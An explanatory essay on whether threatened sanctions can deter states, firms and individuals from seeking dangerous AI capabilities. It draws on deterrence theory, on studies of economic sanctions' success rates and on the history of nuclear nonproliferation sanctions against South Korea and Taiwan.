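# Whether Threatened Sanctions Can Deter Actors Seeking Dangerous AI Capabilities

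## What has to be true for a threatened sanction to deter?

A sanction is a penalty that an authority threatens or imposes for a forbidden act. Newspapers mostly use the word for trade restrictions and asset freezes aimed at foreign governments, but lawyers also use it for fines, the loss of a licence and prison. A threatened sanction deters an actor if it makes the actor refrain from an act by making it expect a worse result from acting than from refraining. States try to deter invaders, smugglers, polluters and burglars with such threats. Since the early Cold War, strategists and economists have worked out in some detail what makes these threats succeed, and their answers are relevant to deterring states, companies and individuals from seeking AI capabilities that could cause a catastrophe.

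### Dangerous AI capabilities and the routes to them

A dangerous AI capability is one that could cause mass harm or escape human control. Examples would be guiding a novice through the hard steps of making a biological weapon, or breaking into computer networks without a human operator. Actors can acquire such capabilities in several ways, which differ a good deal in cost and visibility.

Training a model from scratch is the most expensive route. The developer needs skilled engineers and must run a learning program over an enormous amount of data, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Only states and well-funded companies can do this for the most capable models. A developer short of chips can buy them, rent time on someone else's, or turn to smugglers where export rules forbid the sale.

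An actor can also skip most of the training. A finished model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file has the model but still needs chips to run it. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without the file. The copier asks another developer's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The cheapest option is to misuse an existing model, either by getting a commercial service to answer requests it is meant to refuse or by downloading a model with published weights and removing its safeguards.

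A large training project has buildings, staff, bank accounts and suppliers, which give investigators plenty to notice and courts plenty to take away. Someone using a downloaded model at home shows almost nothing before acting. Many routes to dangerous capabilities also depend on facilitators, the people or firms that supply the principal actor with chips, computing power, money, expertise or other needs. A government can threaten facilitators as well as the principal, or instead of the principal.

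### Deterring and compelling, punishing and denying

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats meant to keep an adversary from starting something from threats meant to make it do something. He coined the word "compellence" for the second kind, which includes threats meant to make an adversary stop or undo what it has already begun.

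Deterring differs from compelling mostly in timing and in who has to move first. A state that wants to deter announces its threat, prepares to carry it out, and waits. The threat needs no expiry date, and the adversary decides whether to make the first move. A state that wants to compel has to set a deadline, and often has to act first by hurting the adversary until it gives in. It must therefore choose pressure that it can itself bear for that long and can stop once the adversary complies. A demand to "do nothing" is also clearer than a demand to "go back", which leaves open how far the adversary must go.

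Rosenberg and Tama (2019), in *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal*, apply the distinction to economic sanctions. Dissuading a country from beginning a nuclear weapons programme is deterrence, and inducing it to dismantle one is compellence. They argue that sanctions often have more potential to deter, although governments typically impose them to compel. The same threat can shift from deterrence to compellence as an AI project advances. Before a company starts training a forbidden model, it can comply by forgoing a plan. Halfway through, it would have to abandon work it has paid for, and somebody has to decide whether compliance means pausing, deleting the weights, or letting inspectors into the data centre.

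Deterrence can also be divided into punishment and denial, a distinction the political scientist Glenn Snyder drew in 1960. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm something the actor values if it acts, while deterrence by denial discourages the act by making it unlikely to succeed. According to the Royal Australian Navy (2025), Snyder argued that a state can deter without threatening punishment if it can deny the other side the gains from its move. Securing model weights so that thieves expect to fail is denial, and threatening them with prison is punishment.

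Denial overlaps with plain obstruction, which works even on actors who are not discouraged at all. Schelling illustrates the difference with jail in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book. Jail meant to confine criminals succeeds when many of them are behind bars, while jail meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds when few have to be locked up. An export ban on chips can work both ways. It may obstruct a developer that fears nothing by physically keeping hardware from it, and its penalties may deter by punishment, frightening a dealer who could easily have shipped the hardware.

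### When refraining is the better choice

According to Schaub (2009), a threatened sanction must make the expected value of defiance lower for the adversary than that of compliance. Expected value is the sum of the worth of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Denial lowers the expected value of defiance by reducing its benefits, while punishment lowers it by increasing the harm that follows.

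A simple version needs four quantities. Let *B* be the value of the prize to the actor, *q* the chance that the attempt succeeds, *S* the size of the penalty and *p* the chance of suffering it. The attempt is then worth *qB* − *pS*. Set the value of refraining at zero, and the actor refrains when

*qB* − *pS* ≤ 0.

The product *pS* is the expected penalty, and it has to be at least as large as the expected prize *qB*.

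Suppose the prize is worth 100, the attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, and the penalty would cost the actor 100. With a 20 per cent chance of punishment, the attempt is worth 30 − 20 = +10, so the actor goes ahead. If the chance of punishment rises to 40 per cent, the attempt is worth 30 − 40 = −10, so the actor refrains. At the original 20 per cent, the authority could also have deterred the attempt by raising the penalty to 150 or more, or by using denial to cut the chance of success to 20 per cent or less.

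Now suppose the actor values the same prize at 1,000. The expected prize is 300, so at a 40 per cent chance of punishment the penalty has to reach 750. That may be more than the actor can lose. If everything it has to lose is worth 100, better detection won't deter it either, because even certain punishment takes away only 100 against an expected gain of 300. Denial can still deter such an actor, but only by making success very unlikely. With a 40 per cent chance of losing 100, the chance of success must fall to 4 per cent before the attempt stops being worthwhile.

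The size of the penalty needed to deter an attempt also depends on how far the attempt has progressed. The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva observe in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) that a large attack is the end of a long process of recruiting, financing and preparation, and that success is more uncertain early on. A milder penalty or a lower chance of detection can therefore deter as well at an early stage as a heavier penalty or a higher chance of detection would later. In the first example, deterring an actor with a 30 per cent chance of success takes an expected penalty of 30. Once success is 90 per cent likely, it takes 90. Trager and Zagorcheva add that people willing to die for an attack that is certain to succeed may be unwilling to begin one that could easily fail.

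The formula assumes that punishment is equally likely whether the attempt succeeds or fails, so it does not fit an actor that expects success to put it beyond anyone's reach. It also sets the value of refraining at zero, which ignores what an actor may expect to lose by holding back. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), argued that states trying to deter often make this second mistake. They suppose that the adversary is tempted by gains, when the adversary believes that it will suffer grave losses unless it acts. Japan in 1941 and China in 1950 both believed that their position would erode drastically if they did not fight, and on Jervis's reading American leaders did not understand this. In the example, an actor that expects to lose 15 by holding back, and to escape that loss by acting, will choose the attempt even though it is worth −10. A government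 convinced that a rival is about to overtake it in AI could reason in the same way.

### Beliefs about the penalty

All of these quantities are the actor's own estimates. According to Jervis, one side deters another by convincing it that the expected punishment outweighs the expected value of the act, and the threat can fail if the two sides disagree about how much the punishment would hurt or how likely it is.

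Some threats fail because the target welcomes the penalty. President Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send troops into a Cuban internal conflict if the fighting led to raids on American property. Both factions thought American intervention would favour them, so both began harassing Americans. More often, the authority misjudges how much the target values the prize. American officials in the 1960s worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam believable. In Jervis's account, they underrated how much the North valued reunification, and so overlooked the possibility that it would rather fight the threatened war than concede. Making a threat more credible does not deter an actor who, like the one who values the prize at 1,000, would rather accept the penalty than give up the prize.

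Errors can also help the authority making the threat. In the 1930s, British planners overestimated the damage from each ton of German bombs by a factor of 25, and wrongly believed Germany had both a plan and the capacity to destroy London from the air. Jervis calls this self-deterrence. He thought mistakes about what the other side values were probably a less important cause of deterrence failure than mistakes about credibility, though he said firm conclusions were hard to draw.

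### What a threat of punishment needs

Trager and Zagorcheva set out the conditions under which threats succeed in the hard case of terrorism. For both punishment and denial, the threatened party must understand the threat, and calculations of gain and loss must sufficiently influence what it does. Punishment also requires the deterring side to be able to hold at risk something the adversary values more than its expected gain from acting. The adversary must believe both that it will be punished if it acts and that it will be spared if it does not.

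Understanding the threat depends on a line that both sides can see. Schelling illustrated the difficulty with a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades, and the parent never faces a clear act of disobedience. When capabilities grow by degrees, developers can use the same tactic. If a rule forbids "dangerous" models without saying how to measure the danger, a developer can keep building slightly stronger models without ever clearly triggering the penalty.

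A threat's credibility depends partly on whether the authority can find and reach the offender, and partly on whether it has a reason to punish. Punishing often harms the punisher too, and it does not undo the forbidden act. Zagare (2023) sees this as a logical flaw in classical deterrence theory, which he says assumes that players are rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others. He quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that the enemy must expect "us to be vindictive and irrational" if it attacks.

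The usual answer is to consider more than the single case. Trager and Zagorcheva allow for short-term sacrifice and require only that carrying out the threat not leave the deterring side worse off over the long run. A state that punishes one offense may gain a reputation that prevents later ones. This is plausible, but Jervis found very little evidence on how such reputations form, how fast they decay, or whether they carry over from one kind of dispute to another. Zagare's objection also applies much more strongly to nuclear retaliation than to ordinary court cases. A government loses little by jailing a chip smuggler, and judges do not have to be vindictive to pass the sentence. The government loses a good deal more by crippling a company on which its own economy or army relies, so the company may reasonably doubt that threat.

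The promise to spare an actor that refrains is what strategists call assurance, and it is easy to neglect. Schelling's example is "One more step and I shoot", which deters only because the listener assumes that stopping will keep him safe. The formula shows why. Suppose that an actor who refrains still has a chance *r* of suffering the penalty. Refraining is now worth −*rS*, and the condition becomes

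*qB* ≤ (*p* − *r*)*S*.

Deterrence depends on how much the actor's own conduct changes its chance of punishment. In the first example, the actor faces a 40 per cent chance of punishment if it acts. If it also faces a 20 per cent chance when it refrains, acting is worth −10 and refraining −20, so it goes ahead.

More power to punish can weaken deterrence if it weakens the assurance that a target who complies won't be punished. In Trager and Zagorcheva's Cold War example, additional nuclear weapons may increase a state's incentive to strike first, which makes its promise of restraint harder to believe and gives the adversary a reason to strike before it does. Economic sanctions have a similar problem, because a target that expects to stay on the list whatever it does has little reason to behave better. Rosenberg and Tama complain that the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran and Cuba after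 lifting them under negotiated agreements, and that the Treasury's sanctions office removed only 52 people and entities from its lists in 2018, compared with 450 in 2014.

### Opposed interests and imperfect reasoning

The need for assurance also explains why deterrence is impossible between parties whose preferences are exactly opposite. If a penalty that lowers the actor's payoff by 100 raises the authority's by 100, the authority gains by punishing whether or not the actor has obeyed, and the actor knows it. The actor's chance of punishment is the same either way, so *r* equals *p*, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, and any attempt with some chance of success is worth making. The two sides have nothing to bargain over, because no outcome is better for both than each doing its worst.

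The two sides in an ordinary conflict seldom have exactly opposed interests. An authority that jails a smuggler would rather have had no smuggling and no prisoner, and the smuggler would rather be free. Schelling held that coercion can work when the threatening side gets little satisfaction from the adversary's pain itself, and when complying would hurt the adversary less than the threatened punishment would. Even an actor that is strongly committed to its goal may agree with its enemy that some outcomes are better than others. This is one reason Trager and Zagorcheva sort terrorist groups by which of their aims a state could accommodate, as well as by how determined they are.

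Trager and Zagorcheva respond to the common objection that the actors who matter most are too irrational for threatened sanctions to deter. They argue that terrorist groups, if not every individual in them, usually have ranked goals and choose strategies that advance them, and have often put interest ahead of doctrine when choosing allies. They quote Jervis (1979), who wrote in *Deterrence Theory Revisited* that "much less than full rationality is needed" for the main lines of deterrence theory to hold. Jervis was otherwise quite critical of the theory in that essay, complaining that its boundaries were unclear, that it did not explain how to change an adversary's motives, and that it ignored rewards.

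His point about rationality holds up numerically. The actor only has to become less willing as punishment becomes more likely or more severe, which doesn't require multiplying probabilities, and the authority can allow for some error by setting a larger penalty. Suppose the true chance of punishment is 40 per cent, but the actor in the first example puts it at 20. A penalty of 100 fails because the actor expects to lose 20 and gain 30. A penalty of 200 raises the expected loss to 40, so the actor refrains. A larger penalty won't work if the actor doesn't have that much to lose, or if it is so sure of escaping notice that it puts the chance of punishment at zero, in which case no penalty is large enough, however sensibly it reasons about everything else.

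## Does the poor record of imposed sanctions show that threats fail?

Governments that impose economic sanctions usually fail to get what they demand. Researchers call the government that threatens or imposes sanctions the "sender" and the government it wants to move the "target". The best-known count of results is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its 1990 edition covers 115 episodes since 1914. It classes 40 of them, or 35 per cent, as successes, meaning that the sender achieved some or all of its stated goals, according to Nooruddin's *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy* (2002). Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's success rate for sanctions imposed after 1973 was only 24 per cent, according to Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003).

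In 1997 Robert Pape, another political scientist, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted five. By Nooruddin's account, Pape held that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of them, that in 8 there was no evidence that the target conceded, that 6 were not economic sanctions at all, and that 3 were indeterminate. That leaves a success rate of about 4 per cent. Much of the disagreement is about cause. If a sender reached its goal during a sanctions episode because its army won, Pape would not credit the sanctions.

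The main newer source is the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes 1,412 cases, of which 845 led to sanctions and 567 involved only threats. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) used only the cases with a recorded threat and complete information. It counted full or partial concessions by the target as successes, and found 93 successes among 285 imposed sanctions, or 33 per cent. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) used a looser standard that also counted negotiated settlements.

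About a third of imposed sanctions succeed on the usual definitions, and far fewer on Pape's. But many sanctioned governments had already heard the threat and refused to give in. We can therefore learn little from these rates about governments that gave in to a threat alone.

### The targets that never appear

A government that expects sanctions to hurt more than compliance has good reason to comply while they are still only a threat. If it does, its case never appears in a list of imposed sanctions. The list is therefore mostly made up of governments that thought they could bear the sanctions or doubted that they would come. Social scientists call this a selection effect. Judging a burglary law by interviewing burglars in prison has the same problem, because it leaves out the people the law deterred.

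Drezner reasoned that if the effect was real, many disputes should end at the threat stage, and targets should concede more often in those disputes than in ones where the sender imposed sanctions. The existing data could not settle the matter because only five cases in Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's collection ended with a threat. Threats over security often leave little trace because a target does not want to advertise that it gave in, and a sender may want to hide that it backed down or to spare an ally embarrassment. When Drezner looked closely at Russia's use of sanctions in the 1990s, he found 39 cases, while the standard source listed five.

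He therefore turned to American disputes over foreign trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection, where a formal legal process puts threats on the record. He counted a case as a success if the target made a significant change in practice, usually by passing and enforcing a law. In the trade disputes, targets made such concessions in 56 per cent of the cases that ended with a threat and 33 per cent of those that ended in sanctions. For labour standards the figures were 58 per cent and zero, though the United States had imposed sanctions in only seven cases. For the environment they were 92 and 53 per cent. Many of the environmental targets that conceded after the United States imposed sanctions did so within days, apparently because they had thought the threat was a bluff.

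Across all three groups, targets conceded in 90 of the 135 cases that ended at the threat stage (67 per cent) and in 25 of the 60 in which sanctions were imposed (42 per cent). The 67 per cent figure overstates the chance that a threat will work, because it leaves out the 60 cases in which the target defied the threat and the sender carried it out. If each of those cases did begin with a threat, threats alone succeeded in 90 of 195 cases, or 46 per cent. Morgan and Kobayashi's data allow the same calculation.

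| | Yielded to the threat, out of all threats | Yielded to the threat, out of cases that ended without sanctions | Yielded after sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drezner | 90 of 195 (46%) | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |
| Morgan and Kobayashi | 134 of 625 (21%) | 134 of 340 (39%) | 93 of 285 (33%) |

Threats did much worse in the broader dataset, which covers many senders and includes security disputes as well as trade. Only about one in five worked before sanctions began. Even so, targets that yielded to the threat alone account for 59 per cent of all successes in Morgan and Kobayashi's data and 78 per cent in Drezner's, and a study of imposed sanctions alone would miss these cases.

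Pape and others think we can learn little about disputes over territory or weapons from trade disputes, because the two are too different. Drezner replies that higher stakes should lower success rates at both stages without changing the stage at which most successes occur. His reply is reasonable if bargaining works the same way in both kinds of dispute, which he assumes. But because higher stakes should lower success rates, his 46 per cent figure should not be applied to a government deciding whether to give up a weapon.

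Nooruddin jointly estimated what made US sanctions likely and what made them succeed, using data on the countries that the United States might have sanctioned in each year after the Second World War. The unmeasured factors affecting the two outcomes had a correlation of −0.85, meaning that factors that made sanctions more likely also tended to make them less likely to work. This is what one would expect if the targets most willing to yield had already done so before sanctions were imposed.

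Drezner was not satisfied with this evidence, although it supported his side. Nooruddin's model has no threat stage, so it cannot show that threats removed the pliable targets. It also treats each year of a sanction as a separate observation and allows success only in the last year, so a long embargo such as the one on Cuba adds a failure every year and strongly affects the result. Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. As Drezner concedes, a sender may never threaten a target that it expects to resist, and such a case counts as neither a failed threat nor a failed sanction.

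### A game with weak and tough targets

Senders may know that imposed sanctions seldom work and still impose them to please voters at home. T. Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers gave another explanation in an unpublished but widely cited 1999 conference paper. In their game-theoretic model, the sender imposes sanctions because it cannot tell which targets are bluffing.

Suppose a sender threatens 100 targets. Eighty are weak, meaning they would comply soon after sanctions began. The other twenty are tough and would endure sanctions indefinitely. Each target knows its own type, but the sender knows only the proportions. Each target first decides whether to yield to the threat. If it holds out, the sender either backs down or imposes sanctions, and a sanctioned target then complies or stands firm.

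The sender gains 10 if the target yields. It loses 1 if sanctions are brief and 3 if they last. A weak target gains 6 by getting its way and loses 6 under brief sanctions. Once sanctions have begun, the weak target does better by complying only if it would lose more than 12 under lasting sanctions, so we assume it would lose 15.

| Outcome | Sender | Weak target |
|---|---|---|
| Target yields to the threat | 10 | 0 |
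| Target holds out and sender backs down | 0 | 6 |
| Sender imposes sanctions and target complies | 10 − 1 = 9 | −6 |
| Sender imposes sanctions and target stands firm | −3 | 6 − 15 = −9 |

Tough targets always hold out, while weak targets and the sender each choose based on what they expect the other to do. If every weak target yielded, the sender would know that any target still holding out was tough, and would back down rather than lose 3. A weak target could then get 6 by holding out too. If every weak target held out, sanctions would be worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 3 = 6.6 to the sender on average, so it would impose them every time. A weak target would then lose 6 by holding out and would do better to yield.

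In the stable outcome, or equilibrium, some but not all weak targets therefore bluff, and the sender punishes some but not all of the targets that hold out. A weak target will sometimes yield and sometimes bluff only if both are worth the same to it. Yielding is worth 0. If the sender imposes sanctions with probability *x*, bluffing is worth 6(1 − *x*) − 6*x*. Setting this equal to 0 gives *x* = 1/2, so the sender must punish half of the targets that hold out.

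Likewise, the sender will punish only some of those holding out if sanctions are worth the same to it as backing down, which is worth 0. Let *w* be the share of weak targets among those holding out. Sanctions are then worth 9*w* − 3(1 − *w*) to the sender, which equals 0 when *w* = 1/4. The twenty tough targets must therefore make up three-quarters of those holding out, so the total is 26.7, of which 6.7 are weak.

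The other 73.3 weak targets yield to the threat. The sender imposes sanctions on half of the 26.7 targets that hold out, or 13.3, and backs down from the rest. A quarter of those sanctioned, or 3.3, are weak and comply. Imposed sanctions therefore succeed only a quarter of the time, while the policy as a whole gets about 77 of the 100 targets to comply.

The sender gains 9 from each of the 3.3 targets that comply after being sanctioned and loses 3 on each of the 10 that don't, so it breaks even on the sanctions themselves. It benefits from the 73 targets that yield to the threat, because they would have held out against a sender they knew always backed down. An observer who saw only the ten failures could easily advise the sender to stop imposing sanctions, but the threat would stop working if it did.

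In the model, a low success rate for imposed sanctions doesn't show that threats succeed, because the share of weak targets among those holding out depends only on the sender's payoffs, not on how many targets in the population are weak. If only 50 of the 100 targets were weak, imposed sanctions would still succeed exactly a quarter of the time, but just 33 targets would yield to the threat and the policy would move about 42 in total. The same 25 per cent success rate is therefore compatible with a policy that moves most targets and with one that fails on most of them. Distinguishing between the two requires counting outcomes at the threat stage.

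### Testing the game

Morgan and Kobayashi's 2021 article tested this model, so Morgan was checking his own earlier work. They examined whether senders and targets respond to each other's costs and stakes as the model predicts. In the example, if sanctions cost the sender twice as much, 65 targets yield instead of 73, because more weak targets gamble that the sender will back down. More of the targets that hold out are then bluffing, so the success rate of imposed sanctions rises from 25 to 43 per cent. If sanctions cost the target twice as much, the sender imposes them on a third of the targets that hold out instead of half, because a smaller chance of more painful sanctions is enough to discourage bluffing.

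Under the model, threats should succeed more often when sanctions would cost the sender little and when the sender cares a great deal about the issue. Imposed sanctions should succeed less often under those conditions. Senders should carry out their threats more often when sanctions would cost the target little and when the target cares a great deal about the issue. Some of these six predictions are odd enough that confirming them would have been good evidence for the model.

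The results gave the predictions almost no support. Threats did succeed less often when sanctions would be costly to the sender, as predicted, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Morgan and Kobayashi controlled for trade, alliances, type of government and the clarity of the demand. Contrary to the predictions, threats succeeded less often when the issue mattered to the sender, and senders were more likely to impose sanctions that would hurt the target badly. The importance of the issue to the target made no clear difference to whether senders imposed sanctions.

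In the main tests, neither the sender's costs nor its stakes had a clear effect on the success of imposed sanctions. When Morgan and Kobayashi corrected for selection between the two stages, higher stakes for the sender were weakly associated with failure, as predicted, but so were higher costs, contrary to the model's prediction. Leaving out trade disputes and counting negotiated settlements as successes did not change the overall pattern.

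The measures are crude, and one of the model's failures probably counts for less than it seems. Morgan and Kobayashi treated an issue as important to the sender if it concerned military action, territory or the supply of weapons to a third party, but they also counted all of these as important to the target. Targets may have resisted such threats because of what they stood to lose, which would hide any effect of the sender's resolve. But this explains only one of several wrong results, and Morgan and Kobayashi decline to blame the data. They conclude that the model assumes the wrong causes.

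Simpler findings about threats have held up better. Bapat and colleagues took 18 factors that earlier research had linked to success and ran a regression for every combination of them, 262,143 in all. Severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were both associated with success, at the threat stage and after imposition. In Morgan and Kobayashi's tests, threats that stated clearly what the target had to change were more likely to succeed. Targets seem to respond to the size of the penalty and the clarity of the demand, as the basic theory of deterrence requires, even if they don't make the finer calculations about the sender that the game assumes.

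### Firms that adjust

Morgan and Kobayashi's alternative begins with the firms and citizens who carry out sanctions. A government usually cuts off trade by passing a law that forbids its own firms and citizens to trade, and they may obey, look for loopholes or break the law. Firms on both sides then find other customers and suppliers, move into other business or close. Most game models leave these firms out, though a 2015 model by Navin Bapat and Bo Ram Kwon includes them.

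Cancelling $3 million of annual trade therefore costs the target whatever its firms lose in adjusting, which may be much less than $3 million for every year the sanctions last, and which they pay mostly at the start. Lifting the sanctions does not restore the old position, because a firm that has closed cannot reopen at once, and one that has signed new contracts may have to pay again to switch back.

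In a modified version of the example, lasting sanctions still cost the target 15, but 14 of that falls in the first few months. Once sanctions have begun, complying leaves the target at −14 and standing firm leaves it at 6 − 15 = −9, so it stands firm, even though yielding to the threat would have left it at 0. Morgan and Miers had considered this kind of target and set it aside as peculiar, but Morgan and Kobayashi now suspect that such targets are common. Their account also fits Valentin Krustev and Morgan's 2011 finding that targets that change course under sanctions do so within months, not years.

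Morgan and Kobayashi argue that such a target, which should yield to the threat, sometimes holds out because it is unsure whether the sender will enforce the sanctions. A law that nobody enforces imposes almost no adjustment costs, and the target may need to wait to find out whether the sender will investigate and prosecute violations. Morgan and Kobayashi do not dwell on a further difficulty. Sanctions on a target that will never comply gain the sender nothing in that dispute, so the sender would do better to back down. The threat is credible only if the sender has some other reason to impose the sanctions, such as its reputation with later targets, pressure at home, or a law that applies without a new decision.

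The selection effect therefore remains even though the model failed. In the data that Morgan and Kobayashi used, 134 targets yielded to threats, and such targets are not counted among imposed sanctions, whatever their reasons for yielding. On their account, the distortion could be even worse than in the game, because some targets that would have yielded to a believable threat will never yield once sanctions are imposed. But the model's failure means that theory is not a sound basis for estimating the missing successes. The observed success rate for threats in the broad data is 21 per cent, and a claim that the true rate is much higher needs separate evidence.

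### Counting what did not happen

A more basic limitation of all these figures is that they mostly concern compellence, where the sender usually demands that the target change something it is already doing. Nooruddin restricts his study to sanctions that punish an act already performed. TIES also covers threats, but it leaves out standing threats against states that have not broken the rule. For example, the United States threatens by law to sanction any state that tests a nuclear device or sponsors terrorism, but a state enters the dataset under such a law only when it violates the law. The dataset therefore omits any state that considers a nuclear test and drops the idea for fear of sanctions.

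Morgan and colleagues had a good reason for this rule. Most states have no intention of testing a nuclear device, and counting each of them as a success would make threats look far more effective than they are. Suppose that 10 of 100 states would break a ban if there were no penalty, and that threatening sanctions stops 6 of them. The other 4 go ahead and are sanctioned, and 1 of them gives in. The success rate is 25 per cent if we count only imposed sanctions, and 96 per cent if we count every state that never broke the ban. Neither figure shows that the threat deterred 6 of the 10 states that would otherwise have broken it.

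To find the 60 per cent, a researcher must estimate how many states would have broken the rule without the threat. One way is to count forbidden acts instead of punishments, and to compare actors who would lose much from the penalty with similar actors who would lose little. If violations fall among the exposed group after the threat appears and stay level among the others, deterrence is a plausible explanation. Nicholas Miller looked for such hidden successes in his 2014 study of sanctions against nuclear proliferation. For AI, researchers would count forbidden training runs or diverted chips as well as prosecutions.

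Testing whether threats deter requires a record of what countries did, not only of the sanctions imposed on them. Nooruddin found that the United States was less likely to sanction countries that did a larger share of their trade with it. These countries may have yielded to threats or avoided offending in the first place. But as he points out, the United States may also have been reluctant to punish valuable trading partners, which would have let them offend without being sanctioned. Either explanation would produce few sanctions, so the number of sanctions can't distinguish between them.

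Internal records can help show whether a threat worked in a single case. Minutes showing that officials wanted to go ahead, had the means, and stopped because of the expected penalty would be strong evidence, especially if they resumed the plan when the threat lapsed. A leader's later statement is weaker evidence, because leaders may find it convenient to blame foreign pressure for a decision they made because of cost, or to deny that the pressure had any effect. Researchers also need to check that the actor could have succeeded. A state that gave up because it could not obtain the materials was stopped by obstruction or denial, which is not evidence that it feared the penalty.

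## Have threatened sanctions kept states from seeking nuclear weapons?

The history of nuclear weapons is an unusually good place to look for states that were deterred by a threat. Historians know fairly well which states tried to build the bomb. The threat of American sanctions also became more believable at a known time, the 1970s, when the US Congress began passing laws that required penalties for states that broke nonproliferation rules. Before then, the United States had no sustained record of using such sanctions.

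Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, used this change to look for states that the threat of sanctions had deterred. He compared countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new dataset of US nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes in detail. He concluded that since the late 1970s the threat of sanctions had deterred states from starting weapons programmes, but that sanctions had failed to halt programmes already under way.

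### Dependent states before and after 1976

Miller reasoned that a government considering the bomb weighs how much American sanctions would hurt it, which depends on how much it gets from the United States. He expanded the study into a 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, which *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses, with a reply from Miller. The political scientist Andrew Coe explains there that Miller measured dependence by a country's trade with the United States, the American economic and military aid it received, and the American troops stationed there. Miller treated the threat of sanctions as credible after 1976.

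If the American threat deterred states, new programmes should have become rarer after 1976 mainly among dependent states. They should have become rarer among all states if the bomb had become less attractive everywhere, because of a new treaty or rising costs. Miller's results resemble the first pattern, with dependent states becoming less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions laws were in place. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) attributed most of the decline in new programmes to this deterrent effect.

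Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the researcher. After 1980 the profile lists only Iran and Iraq, neither of which depended much on the United States. Such counts vary with the period and the definition. The list used in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) runs to 2009 and also includes Syria, another state with few American ties. It includes Argentina too, although scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever meant to build a bomb. With so few cases, a handful of decisions about which countries to count can noticeably change a statistical result.

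Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer of Miller's book, points out that once a programme had started, sanctions succeeded in only 3 of the book's 22 cases. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The selection effect would produce a low success rate like this one.

Miller argues that imposed sanctions can still work if they surprise the target. A government may have started its nuclear programme before it had reason to expect sanctions, as South Korea and Taiwan did. Or the sanctions may be heavier than it expected. Fuhrmann says this helps explain why Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down when many countries joined the sanctions.

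### South Korea and Taiwan

President Park Chung Hee of South Korea began a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew an army division from his country. He planned to buy a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials warned his government that the purchase would endanger the financing of its power reactors and its wider relationship with Washington. South Korea dropped the purchase early the next year.

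Taiwan began seeking nuclear weapons after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Under American pressure, its government promised in 1976 to give up reprocessing, but its scientists later resumed secret work. The United States intervened again in 1988, after a senior scientist in the programme defected.

Both governments had strong reasons to want nuclear weapons, because each faced a hostile neighbour that claimed its territory. They gave way because they could not easily replace American protection, arms and trade. But in both cases the threat stopped a programme already under way, so they can't show directly that it kept other states from starting one. South Korea's concession came some months before Congress passed the 1976 law that Miller treats as the turning point. In that case, a private warning from an ally that could withdraw a great deal seems to have been enough without a statute.

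Julia Macdonald, who also reviewed the book, objects that Miller usually infers what governments believed from what they did. Taiwan may have believed the American threats and continued its nuclear work anyway, because it expected the United States to abandon it regardless or because it thought it could hide the work. Its later secret work suggests that it continued at least partly because it hoped to avoid detection. Miller agrees that more records of governments' internal deliberations would have improved the book, but says that language barriers and a lack of declassified documents made them hard to use. Without such records, his case studies are weaker evidence that the threat itself changed these governments' minds.

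### Whose losses count?

The political scientist Etel Solingen offered a related explanation based on domestic politics in *Nuclear Logics* (2007). Outward-looking ruling coalitions rely on exports, foreign investment and economic growth to stay in power, and a weapons programme would scare off their investors and trading partners. Inward-looking coalitions draw their support from protected industries, the armed forces and nationalist movements, which lose less from isolation and may even gain from it.

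Miller's and Solingen's accounts often predict that the same states will abstain. The main case studies do little to show which account is better, since South Korea and Taiwan both relied on export-led growth and American protection. Miller's account better explains the timing, because it predicts a change when the American threat became credible. Solingen's helps explain where dependence comes from. Governments partly choose how much they trade and with whom, and a leader who already wants the bomb may avoid ties that would give foreigners leverage over him. If many leaders did this, Miller's figures would overstate how much the threat itself deterred.

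Miller's and Solingen's accounts should also differ on a government that depends on American military aid but protects its industries from foreign competition. Miller would expect the threat of losing the aid to restrain it, while Solingen's argument gives less reason to expect that.

Sanctions can hurt a country without hurting its ruler. In 2014 Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the army and the ruling party, were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than other regimes. They argued that such leaders see the bomb as protection for their own rule and have fewer people around them who can object. But Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found in 2010 that sanctions destabilised personalist dictators more than military or single-party regimes. Personalist rulers rely more on income from abroad to pay their supporters.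 Trade as a share of the economy may therefore be a poor measure of what such a ruler stands to lose, and he may fear a sanction that cuts off the money for patronage more than a larger one that falls on the public.

### Other reasons not to build the bomb

American allies may also have stayed non-nuclear because the United States protected them. This is a serious alternative to Miller's explanation. Threatening to remove the troops he counts as a source of dependence is a sanction, but those troops also defend the ally, which makes a bomb less necessary.

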